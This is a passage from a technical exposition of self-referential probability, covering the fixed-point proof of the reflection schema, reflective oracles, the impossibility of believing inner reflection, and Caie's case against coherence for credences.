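Let L be the original language and L′ the language with the symbol P added. T is a consistent theory in L, so none of its axioms contains P. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments over L′ that give probability 1 to every theorem of T. The earlier arguments show that A is non-empty, convex and compact.

For any P in A, whether or not it is accurate about itself, let R(P) be the set of all true sentences that place one of P's values in an open interval. Let f(P) be the set of all assignments Q in A that give probability 1 to every sentence in R(P).

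Each member Q of f(P) is accurate about the values of P to within any margin. Q may be quite wrong about its own values, because R(P) describes only those of P. But if P is a fixed point of f, meaning that P is itself a member of f(P), then P assigns probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about its own values, as the schema requires.

The liar sentence shows how f behaves. Let G be equivalent to P('G') < 0.3, and look only at the value of G:

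| P(G) | Values that members Q of f(P) can give G |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 only |
| Exactly 0.3 | Every value from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 only |

The reasoning is the same as in the earlier liar argument, except that Q is certain of facts about P's values, not its own.

If we plot Q(G) against P(G), we get a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3, and a horizontal line at height 0. A fixed point must lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal, and the diagonal crosses the drop at height 0.3. We cannot find this point by applying f repeatedly. If we start from P(G) = 0, the probability of G becomes 1, then 0, and keeps alternating forever.

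### Kakutani's theorem

Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 that set-valued maps of a certain kind have fixed points. His theorem covers finitely many dimensions, and the proof here needs the infinite-dimensional version that Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg published in 1952. Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, states it in a convenient form. Let A be a non-empty, convex, compact subset of a locally convex topological vector space, and let f send each point x of A to a subset f(x) of A. Suppose that

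1. every f(x) is non-empty,
2. every f(x) is convex and compact, and
3. the graph of f is closed.

Then some point x belongs to its own set f(x).

"Locally convex" means that every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood. The space around our infinite-dimensional cube has this property, because open boxes are convex. The graph of f is the set of all pairs (x, y) with y in f(x). It is closed if, whenever pairs in the graph converge to some pair, that limit is also in the graph. (In some spaces checking sequences is not enough to show that a set is closed. It is enough here because L′ has only countably many sentences.)

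The liar also shows why the sets f(x) must be convex. If we remove the inside of the vertical drop, so that only the values 0 and 1 remain at 0.3, the graph is still closed and no f(x) is empty, but the diagonal passes through the gap and there is no fixed point. The argument works for probabilities but not for a truth predicate because probabilities can take the values between 0 and 1 that fill this gap.

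### Non-empty and convex sets

To show that f(P) is non-empty, we need one coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to T and to R(P). We take a model of T and interpret the symbol P by the actual values of the function P. The axioms of T remain true because none of them contains the symbol, and every sentence in R(P) is also true. We then let Q give probability 1 to each sentence of L′ that is true in the expanded model and 0 to every other. Q is coherent and gives probability 1 to T and R(P), so it belongs to f(P). Q is usually not a fixed point. For example, if P(φ) = 0.62, then Q gives probability 1 to the claim that P('φ') is close to 0.62, but gives φ either 0 or 1.

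If P(φ) is irrational and the model contains only rationals, the interpretation cannot use P(φ) itself as a value. The compactness theorem solves this problem, because it says that a set of sentences is consistent if each of its finite subsets is. A finite part of R(P) only requires finitely many values to lie in certain open intervals, and every open interval contains rationals that the interpretation can use instead. So T and R(P) are consistent together and have a completion, which supplies Q.

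The same method gives the middle row of the liar table. If P(G) is exactly 0.3, interpreting P('G') as 0.3 makes G false, so some member of f(P) gives G probability 0. Any finite part of R(P) also allows a value just below 0.3, which makes G true, so some other member gives G probability 1. Mixtures of the two give G every probability in between.

If two assignments are certain of every sentence in R(P), so is any mixture of them, so f(P) is convex. Limits also preserve certainty, which makes f(P) a closed subset of the compact set A and therefore compact.

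A reader of the 2013 draft doubted the claim about convexity. In the instance of the schema with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, one assignment may give φ the value 0.4 and another may give it 0.6, while both give probability 0 to the sentence 0.4 < P('φ') < 0.6. Both satisfy this instance, because neither value lies strictly between the bounds. Their equal mixture violates it, because it gives φ the value 0.5 but still gives the sentence probability 0. The assignments that satisfy this instance therefore do not form a convex set, which raises the question of how the proof can rely on convexity.

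A contains all the coherent assignments that are certain of T, including those that violate the schema. The schema is used only in defining f. For a given P, the list R(P) is fixed, so each requirement on Q has the form "Q gives this sentence probability 1", and any mixture of assignments that meet such a requirement also meets it. Kakutani's theorem requires A and each f(P) to be convex, but it doesn't require the set of fixed points to be convex.

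The set of fixed points is not convex. Let H be a truth-teller, equivalent to P('H') > 0.5. An argument below will show that some fixed points give H probability 1 and others give it 0. A mixture of one of each, with weights ¾ and ¼ respectively, gives H probability 0.75. Since this is above 0.5, the schema would require the mixture to assign probability 1 to P('H') > 0.5, and hence to H, so the mixture is not a fixed point.

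### Why the intervals must be open

We still have to check that f has a closed graph. Suppose P₁, P₂, ... converge to P, Q₁, Q₂, ... converge to Q, and each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ). We must show that Q belongs to f(P), which means that Q assigns probability 1 to every sentence in R(P).

1. Take any sentence a < P('φ') < b in R(P). It is in the list because a < P(φ) < b.
2. Both inequalities are strict, so P(φ) is some positive distance away from a and from b.
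3. The values Pₙ(φ) converge to P(φ). From some point on, they are closer to P(φ) than this distance, so a < Pₙ(φ) < b.
4. From that point on, the sentence is in R(Pₙ), so Qₙ gives it probability 1.
5. The probability that Q gives the sentence is the limit of these probabilities, so it is also 1.

Suppose, for example, that Pₙ(φ) = 0.62 + 1/n, with limit 0.62. The interval from 0.61 to 0.63 contains the limit and Pₙ(φ) for every n above 100. The first hundred assignments do not affect the limit. This completes the check, so by Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to f(P) and therefore satisfies the schema for every sentence of L′.

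Step 3 fails for closed intervals. Let R(P) contain the sentence a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b whenever a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, and suppose that Pₙ(φ) = 0.3 − 1/n for every n ≥ 4. The limit P(φ) = 0.3 lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 1, so every member of f(P) must assign probability 1 to P('φ') ≥ 0.3. But each Qₙ assigns probability 1 to P('φ') = 0.3 − 1/n, and therefore probability 0 to P('φ') ≥ 0.3. The limit Q also assigns it probability 0, so Q is not in f(P).

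With closed intervals, f no longer has a closed graph, but the other conditions still hold. The set f(P) is non-empty because we can still interpret P by its actual values in a model that contains them, and it is still convex and compact. In the plot for the liar, the only value at P(G) = 0.3 is now 0, so the graph no longer has the vertical drop and does not meet the diagonal.

### Axioms that contain the symbol P

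The theorem requires T to be a theory in L, which also limits T's axiom schemas, the templates that yield one axiom for each formula. Peano arithmetic has a schema for mathematical induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. In set theory, the comprehension schema says that the members of a given set that satisfy a formula form a set. Fallenstein noted in a comment under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the theorem as stated allows only formulas without P in these schemas. T therefore cannot use induction to prove that every sentence on some list has probability above 0.9, or use comprehension to form the set of all sentences with probability above 0.9.

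The restriction is needed for the step that shows f(P) is non-empty. Suppose T had the axiom P('φ') = 0.5. If P(φ) = 0.2, then R(P) contains P('φ') < 0.3, which contradicts the axiom. No coherent assignment can be certain of both, so f(P) is empty.

The proof works if T is consistent with all of R(P) for every coherent P. Fallenstein first proposed a weaker condition, that T be consistent with each sentence of the form a < P('φ') < b taken alone, but then withdrew it. Under that condition, T could include an axiom that two such sentences are not both true. The axiom would be consistent with each sentence separately, but f(P) would be empty for any P that makes both true.

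Ordinary schemas extended to formulas with P can meet this condition. For Peano arithmetic, we can interpret P by its actual values in the standard model, the ordinary whole numbers. Induction holds there for every property, including those that involve P. Fallenstein gave a similar argument for set theory. It starts from a standard model, in which the table of P's values is an ordinary set that comprehension can refer to. Both arguments assume that T has a standard model, which is slightly stronger than the original theorem's assumption that T is consistent.

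Axioms that tie the values of P to one another are harder to include in the theorem. Christiano's example comes from a speculative set theory in which every formula defines a set, at least in terms of probabilities. It would contain a set S such that, for every x, the sentence "x is in S" has the same probability as "x is not in x". When x is S, this means "S is in S" has the same probability as its negation, so that probability must be ½. Most coherent assignments violate this condition, and for them f(P) is empty. A proof would have to start from a smaller set of assignments and show that f does not lead out of it. Christiano thought this could be done, but saw no general way to include such axioms.

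### Many fixed points

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, and here there are many. We can find one that gives the truth-teller H probability 1 by rerunning the proof with only the members of A, and of each f(P), that give H probability 1. These smaller sets are still non-empty, because if P(H) = 1, interpreting P by its actual values makes P('H') > 0.5 true, and therefore H true. The sets are also still convex and compact, and the graph is still closed, so there is a fixed point with P(H) = 1. The same argument works for P(H) = 0, and also for P(H) = 0.5, where the members of f(P) can give H any value, as they could with the liar at 0.3. So all three values that the schema leaves open for H occur.

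We have just as much freedom in assigning probabilities to sentences that do not mention P. Given any coherent assignment over L that gives T probability 1, we can run the proof using only the assignments over L′ that agree with it on L. The sets f(P) remain non-empty because we can expand any model of T with the values of P, then mix the expanded models in whatever proportions the given assignment requires. The given assignment therefore extends to a coherent assignment over L′ that satisfies the schema. The schema only requires P to be accurate about its own values. If T is Peano arithmetic, for example, P may give the consistency of arithmetic probability 0.01, provided it also gives probability 1 to the statement that this value is about 0.01.

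The choice of fixed point can matter a great deal to someone who acts on it. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described an agent choosing between two options. The sentence G is equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. Since 0.1 is not below 0.1, G is false and A would pay 10. The agent estimates each option's payoff by conditioning on choosing that option, using the values of the symbol P.

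The reader found an assignment, apparently compatible with both coherence and the schema, that leads the agent to choose B. It assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B, to P('the agent chooses A') being below every positive fraction, and to G having a conditional probability above 0.5 given that the agent chooses A. The agent then expects less than 5 from A, so it chooses B, as the assignment predicted. The schema does not rule this out, because the conditional probability is a ratio of two infinitesimals. Each is within every positive margin of its actual value, 0, but this does not determine their ratio. Another commenter had traced similar cases to the same cause, which is that options the agent never takes have probability 0, and no instance of the schema has to hold conditional on them.

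### Computing a fixed point

The proof gives no procedure for finding P, and no program can compute the values of a coherent P over arithmetic. At best, P is limit computable, which means that a program can print an endless series of guesses that converge to each value, but never shows how close the current guess is. Equivalently, a program could compute the values if it had access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops.

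Such a P exists. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post by Benson-Tilsen on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, contains a method that gives one in three steps when we apply it to the symbol P:

1. Write down axioms stating that the values of P are coherent over T and satisfy the schema, with one axiom for each instance. These axioms are consistent with T, because Kakutani's theorem supplies values that make them all true.
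2. Go through the sentences of L′ in order, and add each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences added so far. The halting oracle can decide this, because a program that searches for a contradiction stops only if there is one.
3. To find the value of φ, look through the resulting complete theory for sentences a < P('φ') < b with a and b closer and closer together. Exactly one real number lies within all these bounds.

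Step 3 takes the standard part of P('φ'), which discards any infinitesimal. The resulting values satisfy the schema. If the value of φ lies strictly between a and b, the theory contains a < P('φ') < b. By the axioms from step 1, the theory also contains the statement that this inequality has probability 1, so the inequality gets the value 1. A different order of sentences in step 2 can lead to a different fixed point, and the method doesn't favour any particular order.

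Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat solved a harder problem. They defined the assignment with a formula of the original language instead of adding P as a new symbol, and the assignment satisfies the schema for that same formula. The difficulty is again in showing that the sets are non-empty, since T may now prove statements about the defined function that contradict R(P).

The definition begins with a search for a proof in T that rules out some finite set of values for the function. If the search succeeds, the function takes exactly those values. Otherwise it takes the values of a fixed point. If T is consistent, the search never succeeds. If it did, T would prove that the search had found this proof, and hence that the function takes those values. But T would also prove that the function does not take them, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore rules out no finite set of values, so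 every f(P) is non-empty and the function takes the values of a fixed point.

However, T proves almost nothing about the particular assignment. The post describes this as a drawback, because an agent would want to reason about its own probabilities in T. It leaves open whether a definable assignment of this kind can be coherent over a theory that proves useful facts about it. One commenter was less worried, because the agent could instead condition on what it observes about its own probabilities.

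### Reflective oracles

The same fixed-point argument works for programs that query an oracle about one another's behaviour. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle. Each query is whether a program M, which may itself consult the same oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than a rational number p. The oracle is reflective if it always answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of yes.

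A liar program asks whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.3, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of returning 1 were above 0.3, the answer would always be yes and it would never return 1. If the probability were below 0.3, the answer would always be no and it would always return 1. The probability is therefore exactly 0.3, and the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time. These figures match those for the liar sentence, where P gives G probability 0.3 and its negation 0.7. (The paper's own example uses a threshold of 0.5, for which the oracle must toss a fair coin.)

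Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist by applying Kakutani's theorem to pairs of tables. The first table lists the oracle's chance of answering yes to each query, and the second lists each program's chance of returning 1. The map gets a new first table by comparing the second table with the thresholds, and a new second table by following each program for one step. The graph is closed for the same reason as before. If a program's chance in the limit is strictly above the threshold p, its chance is also above p in all late members of the sequence, so the oracle always answers yes for those members. The oracle can answer at random when the chance equals the threshold, which corresponds to the vertical drop in the plot for the liar.

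These oracles can be applied to a problem in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs, they cannot both predict each other correctly, because the loser would switch. Fallenstein and colleagues let each player ask the oracle which action has the higher expected payoff, and take that action. The probabilities of the players' actions then form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

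Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. A game with several equilibria therefore has several reflective oracles, and reflectivity does not single out any of them. For suitable finite sets of queries, the paper also constructs a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers, so any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can compute those answers.

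The general existence proof is as non-constructive as the one for P, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that some reflective oracle is limit computable. A reflective oracle therefore need not be a halting oracle, even though it answers questions about what programs return. If this oracle could decide halting, a program could use it to compute, to any accuracy, the oracle's own chance of answering yes to any query. A liar program could then compute that chance for the query about itself and do the opposite of the likelier answer. Its behaviour would not be random, so the oracle would have to predict it with certainty and would be wrong.

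In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended the result to programs that return any of several symbols, not just 0 or 1, and used a stricter definition for programs that may run forever. The 2016 paper let the oracle randomize across the whole range of probability that non-halting leaves open. The stricter oracle treats one number q in that range as the program's probability and randomizes only at q. Wyeth and colleagues prove that limit-computable oracles of this kind also exist. A program with access to the oracle can approximate q by binary search, since each answer halves the remaining range. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the search still converges if it queries q itself and gets a random answer. The search can approximate q to any accuracy but never establishes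 its exact value, much as P is certain of its own values only to within a margin.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies such an oracle to prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining a large class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. If the class contains exactly the computable hypotheses, the combined predictor is not computable, so it is not in the class. But the class of all hypotheses that programs can compute with a reflective oracle contains a predictor that does nearly as well as any member of the class. This class also contains hypotheses built from that predictor's own forecasts.

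This closure affects what the predictor learns. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while an adversary chooses the odd bits based on the predictor's forecasts. Earlier work showed that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor's probability for the correct even bit converges to 1, however the odd bits arise.

None of these oracles is computable. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers questions only about programs that run for a short enough time.

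## What the assignment cannot believe about its own rules

The reflection schema is a rule about P, stated from outside. Each instance requires P to assign probability 1 to one particular fact, such as 0.61 < P('φ') < 0.63. P can assign probability 1 to every such fact while giving a low probability to the claim that it satisfies the schema.

The reader who objected in 2013 that P is certain of a falsehood also raised a worry that depends on this distinction. Let G₁ be the liar sentence with p = 1, which is equivalent to P('G₁') < 1. The schema implies that P(G₁) = 1. The reader suspected that this reasoning could be carried out inside the formal system, which would then prove P('G₁') = 1 and so refute G₁. P would then give probability 0 to a theorem, the negation of G₁. The reply was that the reasoning needs the general schema, and the system contains only T and individual sentences of the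 form a < P('φ') < b. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* makes a similar distinction. Its principle that if φ is certain, then "φ has probability 1" is also certain, is inconsistent as an axiom, but that alone does not rule out a model of the system in which the principle holds for every φ.

### Inner reflection

Inner reflection is the schema written as one sentence of the language:

for every sentence φ and all rational a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

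Every P here is the symbol, and the sentence quantifies over code numbers, so P has to give it a probability like any other sentence. Let C be the sentence "P is coherent", and let R be the conjunction of C and inner reflection. (This R is a single sentence, unlike the set R(P) in the existence proof.)

Researchers who studied R announced two existence results and wrote up neither proof at the time:

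- Some coherent P obeys the outer schema and is certain of C.
- Some coherent P is certain of R but violates the outer schema.

Both follow from the fixed-point theorem if T has a standard model whose real numbers include all of P's values. The arguments below are reconstructions.

To make C certain, we restrict the existence proof as we did for the truth-teller, keeping in each set f(P) only the assignments that give C probability 1. Every P in A is coherent, so C is true in the standard model when we interpret the symbol P by P's actual values. The smaller sets are therefore not empty, and the fixed point satisfies the schema and gives C probability 1.

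For the other result, start with a coherent P that obeys the schema, and interpret the probability symbol using P's values. R is then true in the model. Let Q assign probability 1 to every sentence that is true in the model and 0 to the rest. Q is coherent and certain of R, but its beliefs about the symbol accurately describe P's values, not its own. For example, if G is the liar sentence with p = 0.3, then P(G) is exactly 0.3, so G is false in the model and Q(G) = 0. Yet Q is certain that P('G') = 0.3, which is badly wrong as a claim about Q's own value.

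The method that secured certainty of C does not work for R, because many members of A violate the schema. If P is one of them, then for some φ, a and b, P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, but P gives the sentence a < P('φ') < b a probability below 1. Both of these conditions on P are open, so any assignment that is accurate about P is certain of them, and hence certain that R is false. If we required the members of f(P) to be certain of R, or even to give it a positive probability, f(P) would be empty for such a P.

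### The impossibility result

That shows only that one proof fails. But an early result showed that no coherent P can satisfy the outer schema and also assign probability 1 to inner reflection. A later, stronger result showed that if P is coherent and satisfies the outer schema, then P(R) = 0.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to P('R→G') < 1, where R→G means "if R, then G". We first show within T that R implies ¬G.

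1. Suppose R and G both hold. By the definition of G, P('R→G') < 1.
2. By inner reflection, P gives this inequality probability 1. T proves that the inequality is equivalent to G, and by C, provably equivalent sentences have the same probability. So P('G') = 1.
3. G implies R→G, so by C again P('R→G') = 1. This contradicts step 1.

We now use the outer schema, and reason about the actual values of P.

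4. The sentence R→G fails exactly when R is true and G is false. Since T proves that R implies ¬G, this happens exactly when R is true. So P(R→G) = 1 − P(R).
5. Suppose P(R) > 0. Then P(R→G) < 1, and the outer schema makes P certain that P('R→G') < 1. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1.
6. G implies R→G, so P(R→G) = 1. This contradicts step 5.

For instance, if P(R) were 0.01, then P(R→G) would have to be 0.99 by step 4 and 1 by step 6. The same contradiction arises for any positive P(R).

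The liar sentence G₁ gives a shorter derivation of the same result, since G does not need to mention R. Suppose R and G₁ hold, so that P('G₁') < 1. By inner reflection, P gives this inequality probability 1, and by C it gives G₁ the same probability, so P('G₁') = 1, which contradicts P('G₁') < 1. T therefore proves that R implies ¬G₁. But the outer schema forces P(G₁) = 1, so P(R) is at most P(¬G₁) = 0.

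Liars with thresholds below 1 also limit P(R). By the same reasoning, R implies the negation of the liar with threshold p, and that negation has probability 1 − p, so P(R) is at most 1 − p. The 30% sentence limits P(R) to 0.7, a liar with threshold 0.9 limits it to 0.1, and G₁ limits it to 0.

### A true closed condition with probability 0

The result looks odd given P's trust in closed conditions, because "P satisfies the schema" is a closed condition. An instance of the schema holds if P(φ) ≤ a, or P(φ) ≥ b, or the sentence a < P('φ') < b has probability exactly 1. Each of these three conditions is closed, so each instance is closed, and so is the condition that all instances hold. Coherence is also closed. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* uses this fact to pick out a "least" fixed point, the one with the lowest possible value for the first sentence on a list, then the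 lowest remaining value for the next sentence, and so on.

R therefore expresses a closed condition, and T proves that R implies each of its instances. If P gave R any positive probability, even one in a million, every instance would have at least that probability and so would be true by the earlier rule. But P must give R probability 0. This is consistent, because a true closed condition can have probability 0.

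P assigns probability 1 to the negation of R, the false statement that P is incoherent or breaks the schema somewhere. So if P also assigns probability 1 to its own coherence, it must assign probability 1 to the statement that it breaks the schema somewhere.

Suppose P assigns probability 1 to C. It also assigns probability 1 to G₁, and so to the sentence P('G₁') < 1. By C, this sentence has the same probability as G₁, so P also assigns probability 1 to the claim that the sentence has a probability below 1. According to P, then, the sentence is a true open condition with probability below 1, which the schema forbids. In fact, both probabilities are exactly 1 and the schema holds, and the shortfall that P attributes to them is infinitesimal.

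The 30% sentence shows a milder version. One instance of inner reflection is "if P('G') < 0.3, then P('P('G') < 0.3') = 1". The "if" part is false with probability 0.7, and in that case the instance holds. If it is true, C gives the inequality the same probability as G, which is below 0.3, so the instance fails. P therefore gives this true statement about itself probability 0.7.

Some assignments, like the one Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat constructed, are defined by a formula of the original language. If T proved that such an assignment P is coherent and reflective, P would assign probability 1 to that claim, which the impossibility result rules out. So, as *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* notes, a sufficiently strong T cannot prove that P is reflective, even though someone who also assumes that T is consistent can prove it.

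### The plan to gain strength by conditioning

The impossibility result came out of an attempt to build a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles and, through them, about itself. Christiano and Fallenstein took part in this work. Those involved hoped that the logic would give its own reflection principle a probability above 0, even if a small one. Any positive probability would have been enough to start from, because conditioning on the principle would then raise its probability to 1.

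Suppose P(R) were 0.01. We could condition on R to form a new assignment P₁, with P₁(φ) = P(φ∧R)/P(R) = P(φ∧R)/0.01. P₁ would assign probability 1 to the statement that P is reflective, so we could use that statement as a premise when reasoning about P's probabilities under P₁. If P₁ gave positive probability to its own reflection principle, we could condition again to get P₂, and so on. Logicians extend theories in a similar way. They add "T is consistent" to T as a new axiom, then add the consistency of the enlarged theory, and continue, with each stage stronger than the one before.

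When P(R) = 0, the formula divides by 0, so the plan fails at its first step. Ordinary evidence does not help, because P(R∧E) = 0 for every sentence E. Conditioning on any E with positive probability therefore leaves R with probability 0.

In the discussion of *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, the commenter who was content to let an agent condition on observations of its own probabilities added the proviso that the assignment must not "dogmatically" believe falsehoods about itself. The negation of R is such a falsehood, and no observation with positive probability can change the assignment's belief in it. The same commenter thought the key next step was to find a reflective assignment that gives its own reflection principle a non-zero probability, and accepted that the principle would have to be weaker.

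### An allowance for error

Since the violation that P imagines at G₁ is infinitesimal, it is natural to hope that a small tolerance would make inner reflection believable. One proposal widens the interval by a fixed positive number ε:

if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') = 1.

The idea came from someone trying to escape the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever because it always trusts its later self to do it. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes the paradox and lists a short technical report by Fallenstein, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic". A related case appears in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*. Each agent in an infinite sequence can press a button, and does so if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. The oracle can consistently assign 1 to all these probabilities while no agent ever presses.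 The thought was that, with an allowance of ε, the agent could no longer prove that the probability of an eventual press is above 1 − ε, and so might lose its reason to wait.

The outer schema does not in general make P certain of this weakened principle, even for a single φ. We can show this by adapting the fixed-point proof. Let P(φ) = 0.5, where φ does not contain the symbol P, and let X be the sentence 0.3 < P('φ') < 0.7. Every P that obeys the schema gives X probability 1. But the schema only makes P certain that P('X') is within every positive margin of 1, so we can run the proof with the extra requirement that P be certain of P('X') < 1. The sets remain non-empty, because any finite list of true open conditions leaves room for a value of P('X') slightly below 1. The resulting P is certain that P('φ') lies between 0.4 and 0.6, yet it gives probability 0 to the instance with a = 0.4,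 b = 0.6 and ε = 0.1. Other fixed points might give the principle a higher probability.

If we also relax the certainty at the end, the problem disappears for single instances. For any particular φ, a, b and ε > 0, a coherent P that obeys the outer schema is certain of the sentence

if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

A reply to the proposal proved this in a few lines:

1. Suppose P gives the sentence a probability below 1. Then it gives some positive probability to the case in which a < P('φ') < b holds but the widened condition has probability at most 1 − ε.
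2. In particular, P gives positive probability to the closed condition a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b. So this condition is true, and P(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε.
3. By the outer schema, P gives the widened condition probability 1, which is above 1 − ε.
4. By the outer schema again, P is certain that the widened condition has a probability above 1 − ε. This contradicts step 1.

The wider interval turns the closed condition in step 2 into an open one, so the outer schema applies to it. The bound 1 − ε does the same for the statement in step 4. For the 30% sentence with ε = 0.01, P now assigns probability 1 to the statement that if P('G') < 0.3, then P('P('G') < 0.31') > 0.99.

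### One sentence for all φ

By the single-instance result, P assigns probability 1 to infinitely many sentences, one for each choice of φ, a and b. To rely on its own judgment in general, an agent needs a single sentence that quantifies over all these choices. As with the consistency of arithmetic, assigning probability 1 to every instance does not guarantee assigning probability 1 to the general sentence.

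To be believable, a general principle must also keep ε from shrinking to zero. If the general sentence covers every positive ε as well as every φ, P must give its conjunction with C probability 0, because the two together imply full inner reflection. We can derive this inside the language. If a < P('φ') < b, then some slightly narrower interval also contains P('φ'). Widening that interval by any small enough ε keeps it within the original one, so the principle gives the original condition a probability above 1 − ε. Since this holds for every small enough ε, the probability is 1.

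Whether it can work with a fixed ε is less clear. The reply that proved the single-instance version also mentions a proof by Christiano, recalled from memory without its details, that the general version is impossible when ε is small enough. A follow-up describes the suspected obstacle as a liar-like sentence built from a Lipschitz function that has no approximate fixed point. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and an approximate fixed point is an input that the function moves only a tiny distance. No such function exists on a single probability, since every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has an exact fixed point. The construction would presumably need infinitely many probabilities at once, with the same error margin for all of them.

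The follow-up included a request for someone to check the construction and write it up. It also suggested that this argument might rule out only a slightly stronger principle, one that was equivalent for the proof methods under consideration. So for the general version with a fixed small ε, there is neither a published proof of impossibility nor an example of a P that believes it.

Another suggestion was to let ε depend on φ, so that some sentences get a tighter margin than others. The reply was that this might work, but only if the margin for the self-referential sentence were small enough. Nobody in the discussion had a good rule for choosing such margins, and the idea remains a suggestion.

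Christiano lists the general problem as an open question at the end of *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*: which weaker notions of reflection can a coherent assignment satisfy while giving a high probability to the claim that it satisfies them? A follow-up post in December 2015 offered one answer, though its author said the proof had not yet been vetted. This answer keeps coherence and requires only that P's expectations about its own expectations be correct, so errors in either direction may cancel.

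## Giving up coherence or exact self-knowledge

Assignments that satisfy the 2013 schema are coherent and obey classical logic, but they describe their own values only to within a margin. Philosophers who met the same problem in the theory of rational belief often responded differently. They call an agent's degrees of belief "credences" and use "probabilism" for the thesis that rational credences are coherent. They first state introspection as an exact principle: if an agent's credence in φ is at least a, the agent is certain that it is, and if it is not, the agent is certain that it is not.

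Let π be a liar sentence equivalent to "my credence in π is not at least 1/2". By the liar argument, no credences are both coherent and introspective about π. At least one of these properties must be given up, and Michael Caie argued in 2013 that it might be coherence.

### Credences that change the facts

*Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen 2021) introduces the problem with a case due to Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss prefers candidates who lack confidence. Alice can't hide what she thinks, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces.

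We can also score her credence by its squared error, which is (1 − x)² if she is promoted and x² if she isn't. The expected error is (1 − x)³ + x³, or 1 − 3x + 3x², which is also lowest at x = 0.5.

As the credence in π rises, π's truth value changes abruptly instead of gradually. Every credence below 1/2 makes π true, and every credence from 1/2 upward makes it false. No credence matches the truth value it produces, because the truth value drops from 1 to 0 without passing through the values in between, where the match would have to occur.

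### Caie's case against coherence

A standard argument for probabilism is based on accuracy. Suppose someone assigns credence 0.5 to an ordinary sentence φ and 1 to ¬φ, which is incoherent. The total squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 if φ is true and 0.25 if φ is false. The coherent credences 0.25 and 0.75 have lower errors in both cases, 1.125 and 0.125. For every incoherent pair, some coherent pair has a lower error whether φ is true or false.

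The comparison assumes that φ keeps its truth value when the credence changes, but the truth value of π depends on the credence in π. With credences of 0.5 in π and 1 in ¬π, π is false and the error is 0.25. Changing the credences to 0.25 and 0.75, which should reduce the error, makes π true and raises the error to 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125.

To find the best credences, let x be the credence in π and y the credence in ¬π.

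- If x is at least 1/2, π is false and the error is x² + (1 − y)². The minimum is 0.25, at x = 0.5 and y = 1.
- If x is below 1/2, π is true and the error is (1 − x)² + y², which is always above 0.25.

Coherence requires y = 1 − x, which makes the error 2x² in the first case and 2(1 − x)² in the second. The best coherent pair is therefore (0.5, 0.5). Its error is 0.5, twice that of the incoherent pair (0.5, 1). The 2013 schema also requires (0.5, 0.5), so its assignments are as accurate about π as coherence allows.

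*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) reports Caie's argument that the betting argument for probabilism needs a similar revision, as does an argument from calibration (the agreement of credences with frequencies), and that none of the revised arguments supports coherence. In the betting case, suppose an agent will buy or sell one ticket on each sentence at a price equal to the credence. An agent with (0.5, 0.5) can lose a total of 1 by buying a worthless ticket on π for 0.5 and selling a ticket on ¬π, which pays 1, for 0.5. An agent with (0.5, 1) loses 0.5 on the first ticket and nothing on the second. No credence in π avoids a sure loss, so a sure loss can't be proof of irrationality here.

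There is a good case for Caie's position. It would be odd for an agent who knows how the truth of π depends on its own credence to ignore this when choosing the credence. The incoherence also allows exact introspection, since ¬π is equivalent to "my credence in π is at least 1/2", and the agent is correctly certain of that sentence. But the agent then has a credence of 0.5 in π while being certain of ¬π. And since π and "my credence in π is not at least 1/2" are different sentences, the most accurate credence in the second is 0, although the two are provably equivalent.

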